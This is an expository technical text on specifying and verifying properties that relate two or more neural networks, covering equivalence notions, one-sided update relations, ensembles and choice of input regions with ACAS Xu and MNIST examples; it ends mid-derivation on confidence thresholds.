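# Specifying and checking properties that relate several neural networks

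## What a property over several networks says

A neural network is a function whose weights come from training on examples. In formal verification of neural networks, researchers try to prove statements about such functions for every input in a stated set. Most results concern one network, for instance that small changes to a photograph leave its label unchanged. Other questions involve several networks. An engineer who compresses a network wants to know whether the small version still gives the same answers as the large one, and a team that retrains a model wants to know which decisions changed. A multi-network property is a statement whose truth depends on the outputs of two or more networks, or of two runs of one network, taken together.

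### Networks as functions

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to each resulting number. Verification work usually uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output follows a single linear formula within each region.

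A network with three ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Bollig compares it with a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and remarks that this network's function is harder to make out. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to approximate the maximum. Three test points are not enough to tell how good the approximation is, but we can work that out from the weights. Wherever x₁ is positive and x₂ exceeds it, the second network computes 0.9972·x₂ − 0.0048·x₁ + 0.07. The error therefore grows without bound as x₂ increases, and on (4, 1000) the output is about 2.75 too low. The two networks stay close on small inputs, but no fixed tolerance covers all inputs. To claim that two networks match, one therefore has to specify a relation between their outputs and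 a set of inputs on which it holds.

Many networks are classifiers. They output one score per class, and the highest-scoring class is the answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes class(y) for the position of the largest score, so that class(0.8, 0.2) = 1. A final softmax step often turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest is the network's confidence.

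### Verification as a search for a counterexample

Nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat, so verifiers prove narrower statements. The most studied is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input c, with radius ε, if it assigns every input x within distance ε of c the same class as c.

The statement has a precondition P on the input x and a postcondition Q on the output f(x). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". A verifier tries to satisfy the negation of this property, called the query, by looking for a counterexample, which is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. In a toy example from Albarghouthi, the function adds 1 to its input, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result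 does not exceed 1. The input 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives 1.1.

The solver's query describes a counterexample to the property, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means that the solver found one and the property fails. "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. A sound verifier never reports that a false property holds. A complete verifier settles every instance given enough time, but in practice solvers often time out.

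The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them to turn or to hold course. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which presented an early solver for ReLU networks, an array of 45 small networks can replace the table in under 3 MB. Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks is used. The other five are the inputs to that network: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. The network's five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the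 lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300 ReLUs.

One ACAS Xu property requires the score for clear of conflict to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft using the system. *Reluplex* proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, which does not establish how the networks behave on inputs between those tested.

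### Why separate checks do not settle a relation

Agreement between two classifiers neither implies nor follows from their robustness. If one classifier outputs class 1 for every input and another outputs class 2 for every input, both are robust at every point and for every radius, but they never agree. Two copies of a fragile classifier agree on every input, but neither is robust.

Accuracy leaves almost as much open about whether two networks agree. Suppose two classifiers each label 95% of inputs correctly. They can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so they disagree on at most 10% of inputs, which happens when they never err on the same input. If they make the same mistakes on the same inputs, they never disagree. In a two-class problem with independent errors, they would disagree on 9.5% of inputs, close to the maximum. Replacing one classifier with the other could therefore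 change 1,000 answers on a test set of 10,000 images without changing the measured accuracy.

A rise in accuracy can also hide new errors. If an update raises accuracy from 95% to 96%, the new model may correct all of the old model's errors but be wrong on 4% of inputs that the old model got right. The update would then be worse for someone who relied on those answers.

### Where the questions arise

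Compression is the clearest source of properties that relate networks. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little. Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Each method starts from a reference network that its users trust and produces a candidate network that they would like to run because it uses fewer resources. Bollig notes that if the two networks give the same class on every input that matters, the smaller can safely replace the larger.

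A reference network also makes it easier to specify correct behavior, which is difficult throughout the field. Albarghouthi calls a proof of full functional correctness unrealistic for deep learning because the tasks have no mathematical definition, and he agrees with those who find specification harder than verification. Giving the same answers as a reference network can be defined mathematically. However, a candidate network that matches the reference also repeats its errors, and a proof of equivalence does not reveal them.

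Retraining and repair should change a network only in controlled ways. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) tests repair on the ACAS Xu networks that violate one safety property, which gives 34 repair cases. The property requires that clear of conflict is never the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. A repaired network must satisfy this property and otherwise behave as it did before. To check the second requirement, the study compares the predictions of the repaired and original networks on a large grid of inputs, excluding counterexamples, where the predictions are meant to change. This comparison measures how much predictions typically change, but it proves nothing about inputs between the grid points. A proof would require a property that relates the two networks over a continuous region.

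Even if nobody modifies a network after training, converting it to another file format raises the question of whether the two versions are equivalent. Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the proof then applies to the converted network, which may differ from the trained one.

In other systems, one network's output affects what another network does. If one network estimates distance from a camera image and another steers, a proof that the steering is safe for a range of distances helps only if the estimates stay in that range. The networks in ACAS Xu are coupled more loosely. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the closed loop, in which each advisory becomes the "previous advisory" at the next step and so affects which network runs. For example, with five seconds left until vertical separation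 is lost, the system uses a different network after a strong right turn advisory than after a weak one. Proving properties of each of the 45 networks separately therefore establishes little about a sequence of advisories.

An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and usually combines their outputs by vote. People use ensembles in the hope that the members will not all fail together, which can be stated as the multi-network property that no input in a given set makes every member wrong. Three members that are each 95% accurate may all be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 5% of inputs. A majority vote can even be less accurate than its members. If each pair of members errs together on a separate 2.5% of inputs, and there are no other errors, each member is still 95% accurate but the majority is wrong on 7.5% of inputs.

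### A first property, written out

Albarghouthi's specification language places the precondition and the postcondition in braces, with calls to one or more networks between them. His property for replacing an image classifier f with a smaller, faster g reads:

```
{ true }
r₁ ← f(x)
r₂ ← g(x)
{ class(r₁) = class(r₂) }
```

The precondition "true" places no restriction on x. For every image, r₁ holds the scores from f, r₂ holds the scores from g, and the highest score must be in the same position in both. Any image that the two networks label differently is a counterexample. Albarghouthi considers the property far too strong to hold in practice, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and nobody cares how a network labels them.

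His weaker version takes any image x₁ in a finite set S and any two variants x₂ and x₃ whose pixels each differ from those of x₁ by at most 0.1, and requires f on x₂ and g on x₃ to give the same class. This restricts the inputs sensibly, but it requires more than agreement between the networks, because x₂ and x₃ can be different images. For a fixed x₃, f must give the same class on every allowed x₂, and the same reasoning applies to g. The property is therefore true exactly when both networks are locally robust around every image in S and agree on the image itself. Two ordinary robustness proofs and one comparison per image would be enough to prove the property.

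Agreement on a common input cannot be split into separate checks on each network. Bollig's version requires that, for each x in a set R, the two networks choose the same class as each other. That class may change within R as long as it changes at the same places for both networks, which no check on either network alone can establish. Checking agreement therefore takes more computation, but the question remains decidable. Bollig translates any formula of this kind about ReLU networks, whether it mentions one network or several, into linear real arithmetic, which has a decision procedure. Tool support came later than the theory. VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving queries to verifiers, could refer to only one network at a time until version 2.0.

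### Two runs of one network

Some familiar properties of a single network are already relational. One example is monotonicity, which requires f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x > x′. For a network that predicts house prices, this could mean that a larger floor area never lowers the predicted price. A prediction of 300,000 for one house does not violate this property by itself, but the network violates it if it also predicts 290,000 for the same house with a larger floor area.

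Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, supplied the general theory, with computer security in mind. A trace records one execution of a system. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set, so each run can be checked separately. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and checking it means considering the system's runs together. Their leading example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another run without those commands.

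For an ordinary feed-forward network, the input determines the whole run, so statements about pairs of runs become statements about pairs of inputs. Global robustness, the standard example, requires f to assign the same class to any two inputs x and x′ within distance ε of each other. Local robustness also compares two inputs, but one is fixed and its class is known beforehand, so a single run on the other can reveal a violation. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that global robustness has no such fixed input, so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs.

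They also note that only constant classifiers, like those in the earlier example, satisfy global robustness in this plain form. Any two inputs can be connected by a series of steps shorter than ε, and the class may not change at any step. Usable definitions relax the requirement near decision boundaries. Some limit the change in the scores instead of the class, and some add an extra output that marks an input as not robust. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires the same class only where the network's confidence on one of the two inputs exceeds a threshold κ. This idea also applies to pairs of different networks.

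Monotonicity and global robustness are two-safety properties, meaning that two runs are enough to refute them. Fairness is often one too, when it requires that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute receive the same decision. Boetius and Leue's version of fairness compares as many inputs as the attribute has values, which may be more than two. *SMiLE* (2025) treats monotonicity, robustness and fairness together as "global relational properties". Cordeiro and colleagues use "hyper-properties" more loosely, for guarantees that cover any input and not only those near the data. In Clarkson and Schneider's sense, a hyper-property is one that compares runs, whatever the size of the input set.

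The standard way to check a two-safety property is self-composition. Athavale and colleagues duplicate the network's graph to make one larger network that maps a pair of inputs (x, x′) to the pair of outputs (f(x), f(x′)). *CertiFair* (2022) explains, for fairness, that the original network's hyperproperty becomes an ordinary property of this larger network, so existing techniques apply to it.

This construction does not require the two networks to have the same weights. If a different network g replaces the second copy and both networks receive the same x, their equivalence can be stated as a property of the product. Clarkson and Schneider had already observed, for systems in general, that a policy on a set of systems can be modelled as a hyperproperty of one system, the product of them all. The solver has to choose ten input values for two runs of one ACAS Xu network, but only five for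 two networks on a shared input, although both products contain 600 ReLUs.

Some hyperproperties cannot be handled this way. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a bound on the mean response time over all of a system's executions, which one or two slow responses cannot refute. The same is true of a bound on the disagreement rate between two models, which is the probability that they answer differently on an input drawn from a stated distribution. A single input on which they differ disproves equivalence, but it does not disprove the claim that they differ on fewer than 1% of inputs.

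## Choosing the relation between the outputs

Let f be the reference network, g the candidate, and X the set of inputs on which the relation between them must hold. For an input x, fᵢ(x) and gᵢ(x) are the two networks' scores for output i.

The strictest relation is exact equality, f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. A few changes to a network preserve it, such as reordering the neurons of a hidden layer together with their weights, which leaves the function unchanged apart from rounding. Separate training runs almost never produce equal functions. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, attribute this to the randomness of training, which leads to different weights even in networks with the same layers and neurons. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT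 Solvers*, compared eight pairs of small networks trained to detect three or more consecutive ones in a ten-bit string. For every pair, a solver found an input with unequal outputs in less than 1.2 seconds.

### Scores within ε of each other

ε-equivalence allows a small difference. It requires ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X, where the norm ‖·‖ turns the list of differences into a single number. The L∞ norm takes the largest absolute difference, the L1 norm adds the absolute differences up, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use the outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) as an example. These are 0.1 apart in L∞, about 0.12 in L2 and 0.2 in L1. A tolerance of 0.15 therefore accepts them under L∞ and L2 but rejects them under L1.

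With m outputs, the L1 distance is between one and m times the L∞ distance. If a thousand scores each differ by 0.01, the L∞ distance is 0.01 and the L1 distance is 10. L∞ makes sense when each output matters separately, while L1 is better when someone adds the outputs up, as a shop might do with predicted sales of each product. If the outputs have different units, such as metres and degrees, each needs its own tolerance.

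These inequalities can make some checks unnecessary. For two of their pairs, Eleftheriadis and colleagues proved that the L1 distance never exceeds 5. They also checked with the solver that the L∞ distance never exceeds 10, which took another 48 seconds for one pair and 531 seconds for the other, although the L1 bound already implies this. L2 is less common in verification because squares are not linear, and neither their tool nor that of Kleine Büning and colleagues supports it. From here on, ε bounds the L∞ distance unless another norm is named.

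The tolerance ε has to be based on the application. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest examining counterexamples and judging whether a user would still regard the two outputs as equivalent. Their method also searches for the input on which the outputs differ most, and that difference is the smallest ε for which the property holds. Without such a check, a tolerance can easily be too loose to be useful. In a lane-keeping example, Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared versions of a steering network with a tolerance of 0.5, on a scale where 1.04 corresponds to 60 degrees, so two versions could steer almost 29 degrees apart and still pass. Even with this tolerance, the solver could not prove equivalence within ten minutes.

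### Agreement on the class

Top-1 equivalence is Albarghouthi's requirement that both classifiers choose the same class, here for every x in X. *CEG4N* (2022), for example, requires a quantised network to satisfy it.

ε-equivalence guarantees top-1 agreement wherever the reference network's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest score, exceeds 2ε. Let a be the class that f chooses on x, and b any other class. Then:

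```
gₐ(x) − g_b(x) ≥ (fₐ(x) − ε) − (f_b(x) + ε)
               = (fₐ(x) − f_b(x)) − 2ε > 0
```

If each score of the candidate g is within ε of the corresponding score of f, and f gives class a the highest score by a margin above 2ε, then g also gives a the highest score. For example, if f outputs (4, 3, 1), the margin is 1. With ε = 0.4, the top two scores of g can come no closer than 3.6 and 3.4, so the class stays the same. With ε = 0.6, they can become 3.4 and 3.6, so the class can change. The factor 2 is needed because the highest score may fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. If ε instead bounds the L1 distance between the outputs, these two changes add up to at most ε, so a margin above ε is enough.

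Where the margin is smaller, two networks can have close scores and still assign different classes. In the smallest pair of networks that detect consecutive ones, the scores never differ by more than 5 in total, but the solver found an input that the two networks classify differently. The tolerance of 5 was large because these networks don't limit their scores to a fixed range.

Two networks can agree on the class for every input even when their scores are far apart. If g multiplies every score of f by 10, then (4, 3, 1) becomes (40, 30, 10). The class stays the same on every input, but the first score here differs by 36, and the softmax confidence in the first class rises from about 71% to more than 99.99%. Adding 100 to every score also breaks ε-equivalence, but changes neither the class nor the confidence. The result can therefore depend on whether one compares the outputs before or after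 softmax. Users usually care about the probabilities after softmax, but its exponentials make them harder for a solver to handle exactly.

Top-1 equivalence is also hard to satisfy on continuous sets of inputs. If X is connected and f assigns two different classes within it, X contains points on the decision boundary. The margin between the top two scores of f is zero there, so no positive ε can guarantee agreement. The property holds only if the boundaries of f and g coincide, and even slight retraining usually moves them. Confidence-based equivalence avoids this problem by requiring agreement only where the reference network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

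### Ties and top-k relations

The definition of top-1 equivalence must also specify what happens when two classes tie for the highest score. Kleine Büning and colleagues impose no requirement on such inputs. Eleftheriadis and colleagues choose the class with the lower index. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) requires every class with the highest score under f to have the highest score under g too. Suppose that on some input f outputs (1, 1) and g outputs (2, 0). The input is a counterexample only under this last definition, because the second class no longer has the highest score. If g outputs (0, 2) instead, the input is also a counterexample under the lower-index rule.

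These differences affect proofs because a solver searching for counterexamples tends to find boundary points. Kleine Büning and colleagues exclude ties so that the solver cannot report a violation merely by picking the other of two tied classes. Their solver does not accept strict inequalities, so they require the highest score of f to lead by a small fixed amount. This also exempts inputs on which it leads by less. Ties are more common in networks with 8-bit outputs, which can produce only 256 different scores.

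Two different relations in the literature are called "top-k". Kleine Büning and colleagues require the class chosen by f to be among the k highest-scoring classes of g, so that a candidate that picks a different class should at least make a sensible error. Eleftheriadis and colleagues require f and g to have the same k highest-scoring classes in the same order. Increasing k weakens the first requirement and strengthens the second. Both relations reduce to top-1 equivalence when k = 1, apart from ties.

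In the weaker version, the two networks are not interchangeable. Suppose that f ranks three classes A, C, B and g ranks them B, A, C. Then f's top class, A, is among g's top two, but g's top class, B, is last in f's ranking. A version of the margin argument also applies here. If f's highest score exceeds its (k+1)th-highest by more than 2ε, at most k − 1 classes can overtake f's top class in g, so that class stays in g's top k. For example, if k = 2, ε = 0.5 and f's scores are (4, 3.9, 1), g may choose the second class, but the first will remain in its top two.

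### Successive updates

A team that updates a model every month may compare each version only with the one before. Under ε-equivalence, n updates can then move an output by up to nε, by the triangle inequality. For example, if three versions predict a house price of 300,000, 304,000 and 308,000, each update is within a tolerance of 5,000, but the last prediction is 8,000 above the first. To guarantee that the class has not changed since the first version, the original margin must exceed 2nε, which is 0.24 after twelve updates with ε = 0.01. If the team instead compares every version with the original, each stays within ε of it, and any two later versions are within 2ε of each other.

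Top-1 equivalence does not weaken in this way. If f and g always choose the same class, and g and h do too, then so do f and h. This can fail under the definition that exempts ties. Let f output (1, 0), g output (0.5, 0.5) and h output (0, 1). f and g pass because the first class still ties for the highest score in g, and g and h pass because g has a tie, but the class has changed from the first to the second between f and h. Breaking ties by choosing the lower index prevents this, as does the rule of Teuber and colleagues, since a class that keeps the highest score at each step keeps it throughout.

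The weaker top-k relation is not transitive, even without ties. If three versions rank the classes A, B, C, then B, A, C, and then C, B, A, each version's top class is among the next version's top two, but the first version's top class is ranked last by the third.

### Passing a proven bound to the candidate

ε-equivalence can also transfer safety proofs. Many safety properties are linear bounds on the outputs, of the form c₁f₁(x) + … + cₘfₘ(x) ≤ b. Suppose that a verifier has proved a stronger bound for the reference network, with b − s on the right-hand side. The number s is the slack. Replacing f with g changes each score by at most ε, and so changes the left-hand side by at most ε(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|). The original bound therefore holds for g whenever

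```
s ≥ ε · (|c₁| + … + |cₘ|)
```

For the bound 2y₁ − 3y₂ + y₃ ≤ 10, the absolute coefficients sum to 6. With ε = 0.5, the slack is therefore 3, and the reference network must satisfy the bound with 7 in place of 10. A smaller slack is not enough in general, because a candidate could shift every score by ε in the unfavourable direction. Under the L1 norm, the largest absolute coefficient replaces the sum, so a slack of 1.5 is enough.

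The ACAS Xu bound on the score for clear of conflict involves only one output. Albarghouthi gives the threshold as 1,500 for an intruder at least 55,947 feet away. If the reference network's score never exceeds 1,450 on these inputs, a candidate with ε = 40 stays below 1,490 and satisfies the bound. With ε = 60, the same argument only limits the score to 1,510, so the candidate may still satisfy the bound but needs its own proof. If the proof for the reference network establishes only the 1,500 bound, no positive ε is small enough.

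The rule about margins is the case where the coefficients are 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2. Local robustness can therefore transfer too. If ε is 0.5 and f chooses the same class throughout a neighbourhood with a margin of at least 1.2, then g is also robust there. In every case, ε-equivalence must hold on all inputs that the safety property covers.

The transfer also works from the candidate to the reference, since ε-equivalence is symmetric. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, mention equivalence proofs as an option when verifying many properties of a large network would take too much computation. One could prove the properties for a small network, with enough slack, and carry them over to the large one. This helps only if the equivalence proof takes less computation than the proofs it replaces.

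### One-sided relations

Equivalence treats a corrected mistake as a violation. After an update, people usually want the new model to be right wherever the old one was right, and to be free to differ elsewhere. If y(x) is the correct class, the relation is

```
class(f(x)) = y(x)  ⟹  class(g(x)) = y(x)
```

Top-1 equivalence implies this relation, but the converse is false. If f is right on 95 of 100 inputs and g is right on the same 95 and three more, the relation holds even though the two networks disagree on at least three inputs.

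*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model classifies correctly and the new one incorrectly. The negative flip rate is the share of such inputs in a test set. Two image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy on the ImageNet dataset, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images. Yan and colleagues assume that half of these are negative flips, which gives a rate of 5.2%. The rate is lower if the two networks give different wrong answers on some of these images. Replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 still produced about 3% negative flips.

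*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) introduces negative flip impact, which is the negative flip rate divided by the new model's error rate. It gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, retraining a network left the error rate near 30% but produced 6.44% negative flips, so about 21% of the retrained network's errors were new. Training the new network to stay close to the old network's scores, with extra weight on images that the old network got right, cut the negative flip rate to 2.35% with almost no change in the error rate.

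If each update in a series obeys the rule that no correct answer may become wrong, the whole series obeys it too, but a series may exceed a bound on the negative flip rate that each update meets. Three updates that each turn 1% of answers from right to wrong can together do so for 3% of the original model's answers if the flips affect different inputs and no later update corrects them.

Flip rates come from finite, labelled test sets. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, show how to prove the one-sided relation for every input in a small region around a sample. They have medical devices in mind, where a wearable sensor may run a compressed version of a network that detects seizures or heart problems. Let a be the correct class in the region. Their condition is that, for every other class b and every input x,

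```
(gₐ(x) − g_b(x)) − (fₐ(x) − f_b(x)) ≥ 0
```

Under this condition, the candidate's lead for the correct class over each rival is at least as large as the reference network's. Whenever the reference is right, its leads are nonnegative, so the candidate's are too. The condition is stronger than necessary. If the reference f outputs (5, 0) and the candidate g outputs (2, 0), both are right, but the condition fails because the candidate's lead is smaller by 3.

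The two leads have to be compared on the same input. Suppose the reference network's lead varies between −2 and 2 over the region, and the candidate's lead is always larger by 1. The condition then easily holds. Analyzing each network alone would yield only the ranges −2 to 2 and −1 to 3, which allow the candidate's lead to be smaller than the reference's by as much as 3. Baninajjar and colleagues prove that separate ranges never give a better bound than the joint analysis.

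Another one-sided relation requires the candidate to be safe wherever the reference is safe. In ACAS Xu, the reference can be the original lookup table, and the relation can require that a network never advise clear of conflict where the table advises a manoeuvre. Overall agreement with the table is a poor substitute for this requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites an earlier study in which networks matched the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks match the table only about 57% to 70% of the time in states where the aircraft has to manoeuvre. If such states made up a tenth of the table, a network could match the table in 65% of them and 99% of the rest, and still agree with it in 95.6% of all states.

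Some mismatches are more dangerous than others. Top-1 equivalence rules out every mismatch, including a weak left turn where the table advises a strong one, while the one-sided relation rules out only "clear of conflict" where the table advises a turn. The safety net in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* is a hybrid design that enforces agreement by storing selected parts of the table alongside the network. If an input falls in a stored part, the system returns the table's advice instead of the network's.

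A useless candidate can satisfy a one-sided relation. For example, a system that always advises a strong left turn never advises "clear of conflict" in the wrong place. The same problem arises in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), where a model may either repeat the reference model's answer or abstain. Even if the model abstains on every question, it never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The method therefore also limits how many originally correct answers the model may lose by abstaining.

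### Relations over three or more networks

A property can also relate all the members f¹, …, fⁿ of an ensemble. Majority agreement requires that, on every input in X, more than half of the members choose the same class. Another property requires at least one member to be correct on every input x in X, so class(fⁱ(x)) = y(x) must hold for some i, which may depend on x.

Neither relation implies the other. If three members all choose the same wrong class, they agree but none is correct. If three members choose different classes and one is correct, there is no majority. A correct majority implies both relations. With two classes and an odd number of members, some class always has a majority, so majority agreement always holds and needs no verification.

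The margin argument also applies to votes. Replacing r members changes the vote count of any class by at most r, so the winner stays the same if it leads by more than 2r votes. In an ensemble of five, replacing any one member cannot change the winner of a 4–1 vote, but it may change the winner of a 3–2 vote. If the ensemble averages scores instead, replacing one of five members with a network within ε of it changes the average by at most ε/5.

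Some relations over three networks split into relations over two. For example, requiring a candidate to be right wherever at least one of two reference networks is right is the same as requiring it to satisfy the one-sided relation with each of them. The weaker requirement that it be right wherever both references are right does not split this way. Suppose one reference is right on inputs 1 and 2, the other on inputs 2 and 3, and the candidate only on input 2. The candidate meets the weaker requirement but fails the one-sided relation with each reference, so a solver has to consider all three networks together.

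### Matching the relation to the task

Teuber and colleagues recommend ε-equivalence for regression. ε-equivalence limits the size of each error but not its direction. A candidate that values every house 5,000 below the reference network passes with ε = 5,000, although it undervalues a portfolio of 1,000 houses by five million. ε-equivalence also does not preserve monotonicity. If the reference network values a house at 300,000 and the same house with a larger floor area at 301,000, the candidate can predict 304,000 and 297,000 and still pass.

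Top-1 equivalence suits classification when only the chosen class matters. It misses changes in confidence, which matter if the system refers uncertain cases to a person. The candidate that multiplies every score by 10 would refer far fewer cases. Adding a tolerance on the softmax probabilities would catch this change.

ε-equivalence suits controllers with continuous outputs, provided there is enough slack for their safety bounds to transfer. The one-sided safety relation fits better when the output is one of a few advisories. Both relations compare the networks on the same input, but in operation their inputs soon differ. If a candidate sets a vehicle's speed 0.1 metres per second higher than the reference would, the vehicle is six metres further on after a minute, and the candidate receives different inputs from those the reference would have received. As with sequences of ACAS Xu advisories,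 proving safety then requires analysing the whole control loop.

For model updates, the one-sided relation on correct answers permits improvements and rules out new errors, but it requires labels. It also ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, even if the new error is more harmful, and losses of robustness on inputs that both models classify correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts these losses separately, as robustness negative flips. Researchers also use negative flips to measure what language models lose in an update. But when a model samples its answers at random, one wrong answer may be due to chance, so the relation has to compare distributions of outputs.

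## Choosing the inputs on which the relation must hold

Two networks can satisfy a relation on one set of inputs and violate it on another, so the usefulness of an equivalence proof depends on the set X it covers. An engineer can choose the whole input domain, small boxes around known data points, or the region where the reference network is confident. The engineer can also replace the set with a probability distribution and limit how often the networks may disagree.

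### The whole domain

A proof over the whole domain covers every input the networks can receive, and *CEG4N* defines top-1 equivalence over the whole domain. For classifiers, however, this property nearly always fails, because any difference between the decision boundaries produces counterexamples.

Suppose two networks decide loan applications from a single credit score x between 0 and 1. The reference f approves above 0.50 and the candidate g above 0.53. They disagree on every x between these boundaries, which is 3% of the domain. Moving g's boundary to 0.5001 would still leave infinitely many counterexamples to equivalence. With more inputs, each boundary is a surface, and the counterexamples fill the space between the two surfaces. Teuber and colleagues consider top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove on large parts of the input space, because pruning always changes a network's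 behaviour.

ε-equivalence does not have this problem. Let f give approval the score 20(x − 0.50) and g the score 20(x − 0.53), and let both give rejection the score 0. The approval scores differ by 0.6 for every x, so the networks are ε-equivalent over the whole domain with ε = 0.6, although they are not top-1 equivalent. On any bounded domain, two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent for some ε, but it may be too large to be useful.

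### Boxes around data points

Many equivalence proofs cover only small boxes of inputs. A box of radius r around a data point c contains every input that differs from c by at most r in each coordinate. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) also describes hyper-rectangles, which can have a different width in each coordinate and need not surround a data point.

If a box is small enough, f usually gives one class throughout it, and top-1 equivalence holds if g also gives that class throughout. If f's decision boundary crosses the box, the boundary argument applies inside it. A proof therefore usually succeeds only on boxes that the boundary does not cross.

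Teuber and colleagues use boxes around 100 images from MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each pixel may change by 3 to 6 grey levels out of 255. In other tests, 15 to 24 chosen pixels may take any value while the rest stay fixed. They leave out some queries where the centre of the box is a counterexample, so their success rates do not measure how often the networks agree on the data.

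A proof for such a box covers faint noise on one image, but not other images of the same digit, even very similar ones. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, report that the neighbourhoods of MNIST training images cover 0% of the test images. In their example, changing the pixels of a training image of the digit 1 by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, can make the network classify it as an 8. A box around that image on which the network is provably robust must therefore have a radius below 0.2, but a test image of another 1 lies farther away than that.

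Their result is about robustness. Equivalence can in principle hold on larger boxes, because the altered image is not a counterexample to it if both networks classify the image as an 8. But a box that contains this image also contains part of f's boundary between 1 and 8, and g's boundary would have to coincide with that part for equivalence to hold there.

Boxes work even less well for text. Networks process a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* notes that a box around one embedding may not contain the embedding of any other valid sentence. A proof for that box would then cover only one input that anyone could type.

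Geng and colleagues propose defining regions by the network's internal behaviour instead of by distance. For each digit, they list neurons that are active, and others that are inactive, on most of its training images. The region contains every input that produces this pattern, however far it is from the training data. Up to 84% of the test images fell in regions where they could verify the classification.

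A stricter pattern excludes more images of other digits but also misses more images of the intended digit. A pattern of neurons that behave the same way on every training image of a zero matches 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and 20 images of other digits. If a neuron only has to behave that way on 99% of the training zeros, more neurons qualify, and the resulting stricter pattern matches 775 zeros and one image of another digit. An equivalence proof could also use the input regions that such patterns define, with patterns taken from the reference network.

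### Where the reference is confident

Teuber and colleagues also use the reference network to define the region, but through its confidence, the largest probability after softmax. Let Y be a set of inputs, such as a large box, and κ a threshold of at least one half. Confidence-based equivalence requires, for every x in Y,

```
conf(f(x)) ≥ κ  ⟹  class(g(x)) = class(f(x))
```

The proof covers inputs in Y on which f is confident, even those far from any data point. It leaves out inputs on which f has low confidence, including those close to its decision boundary. The confidence of the candidate g does not matter, so g may give the same answer as f with only 51% confidence where f has 95%.

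In the loan example, f's approval score is 20(x − 0.50), and its confidence is at least 90% on the 78% of the domain where x is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The two networks disagree only between 0.50 and 0.53, so confidence-based equivalence holds at κ = 0.9. It fails at κ = 0.6 because f is almost 65% confident just below 0.53, where g still rejects. In general, the highest confidence that f reaches on any input where the networks disagree determines the smallest threshold that works.

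The set Y is still necessary. Far from the data, a ReLU network is linear along any straight line, so its margin usually keeps growing and its confidence approaches 100% on meaningless inputs. Without limits on Y, the candidate would have to agree on all of these inputs.

### From confidence to margin

Converting the confidence threshold to a margin gives the verifier linear constraints in place of softmax. Let a be f's chosen class among K classes, and let m be its margin over the runner-up. Dividing the softmax formula by the exponential of the highest score gives

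```
conf = 1 / (1 + S),   where S = Σ exp(−(fₐ − f_b)) over all b ≠ a
```

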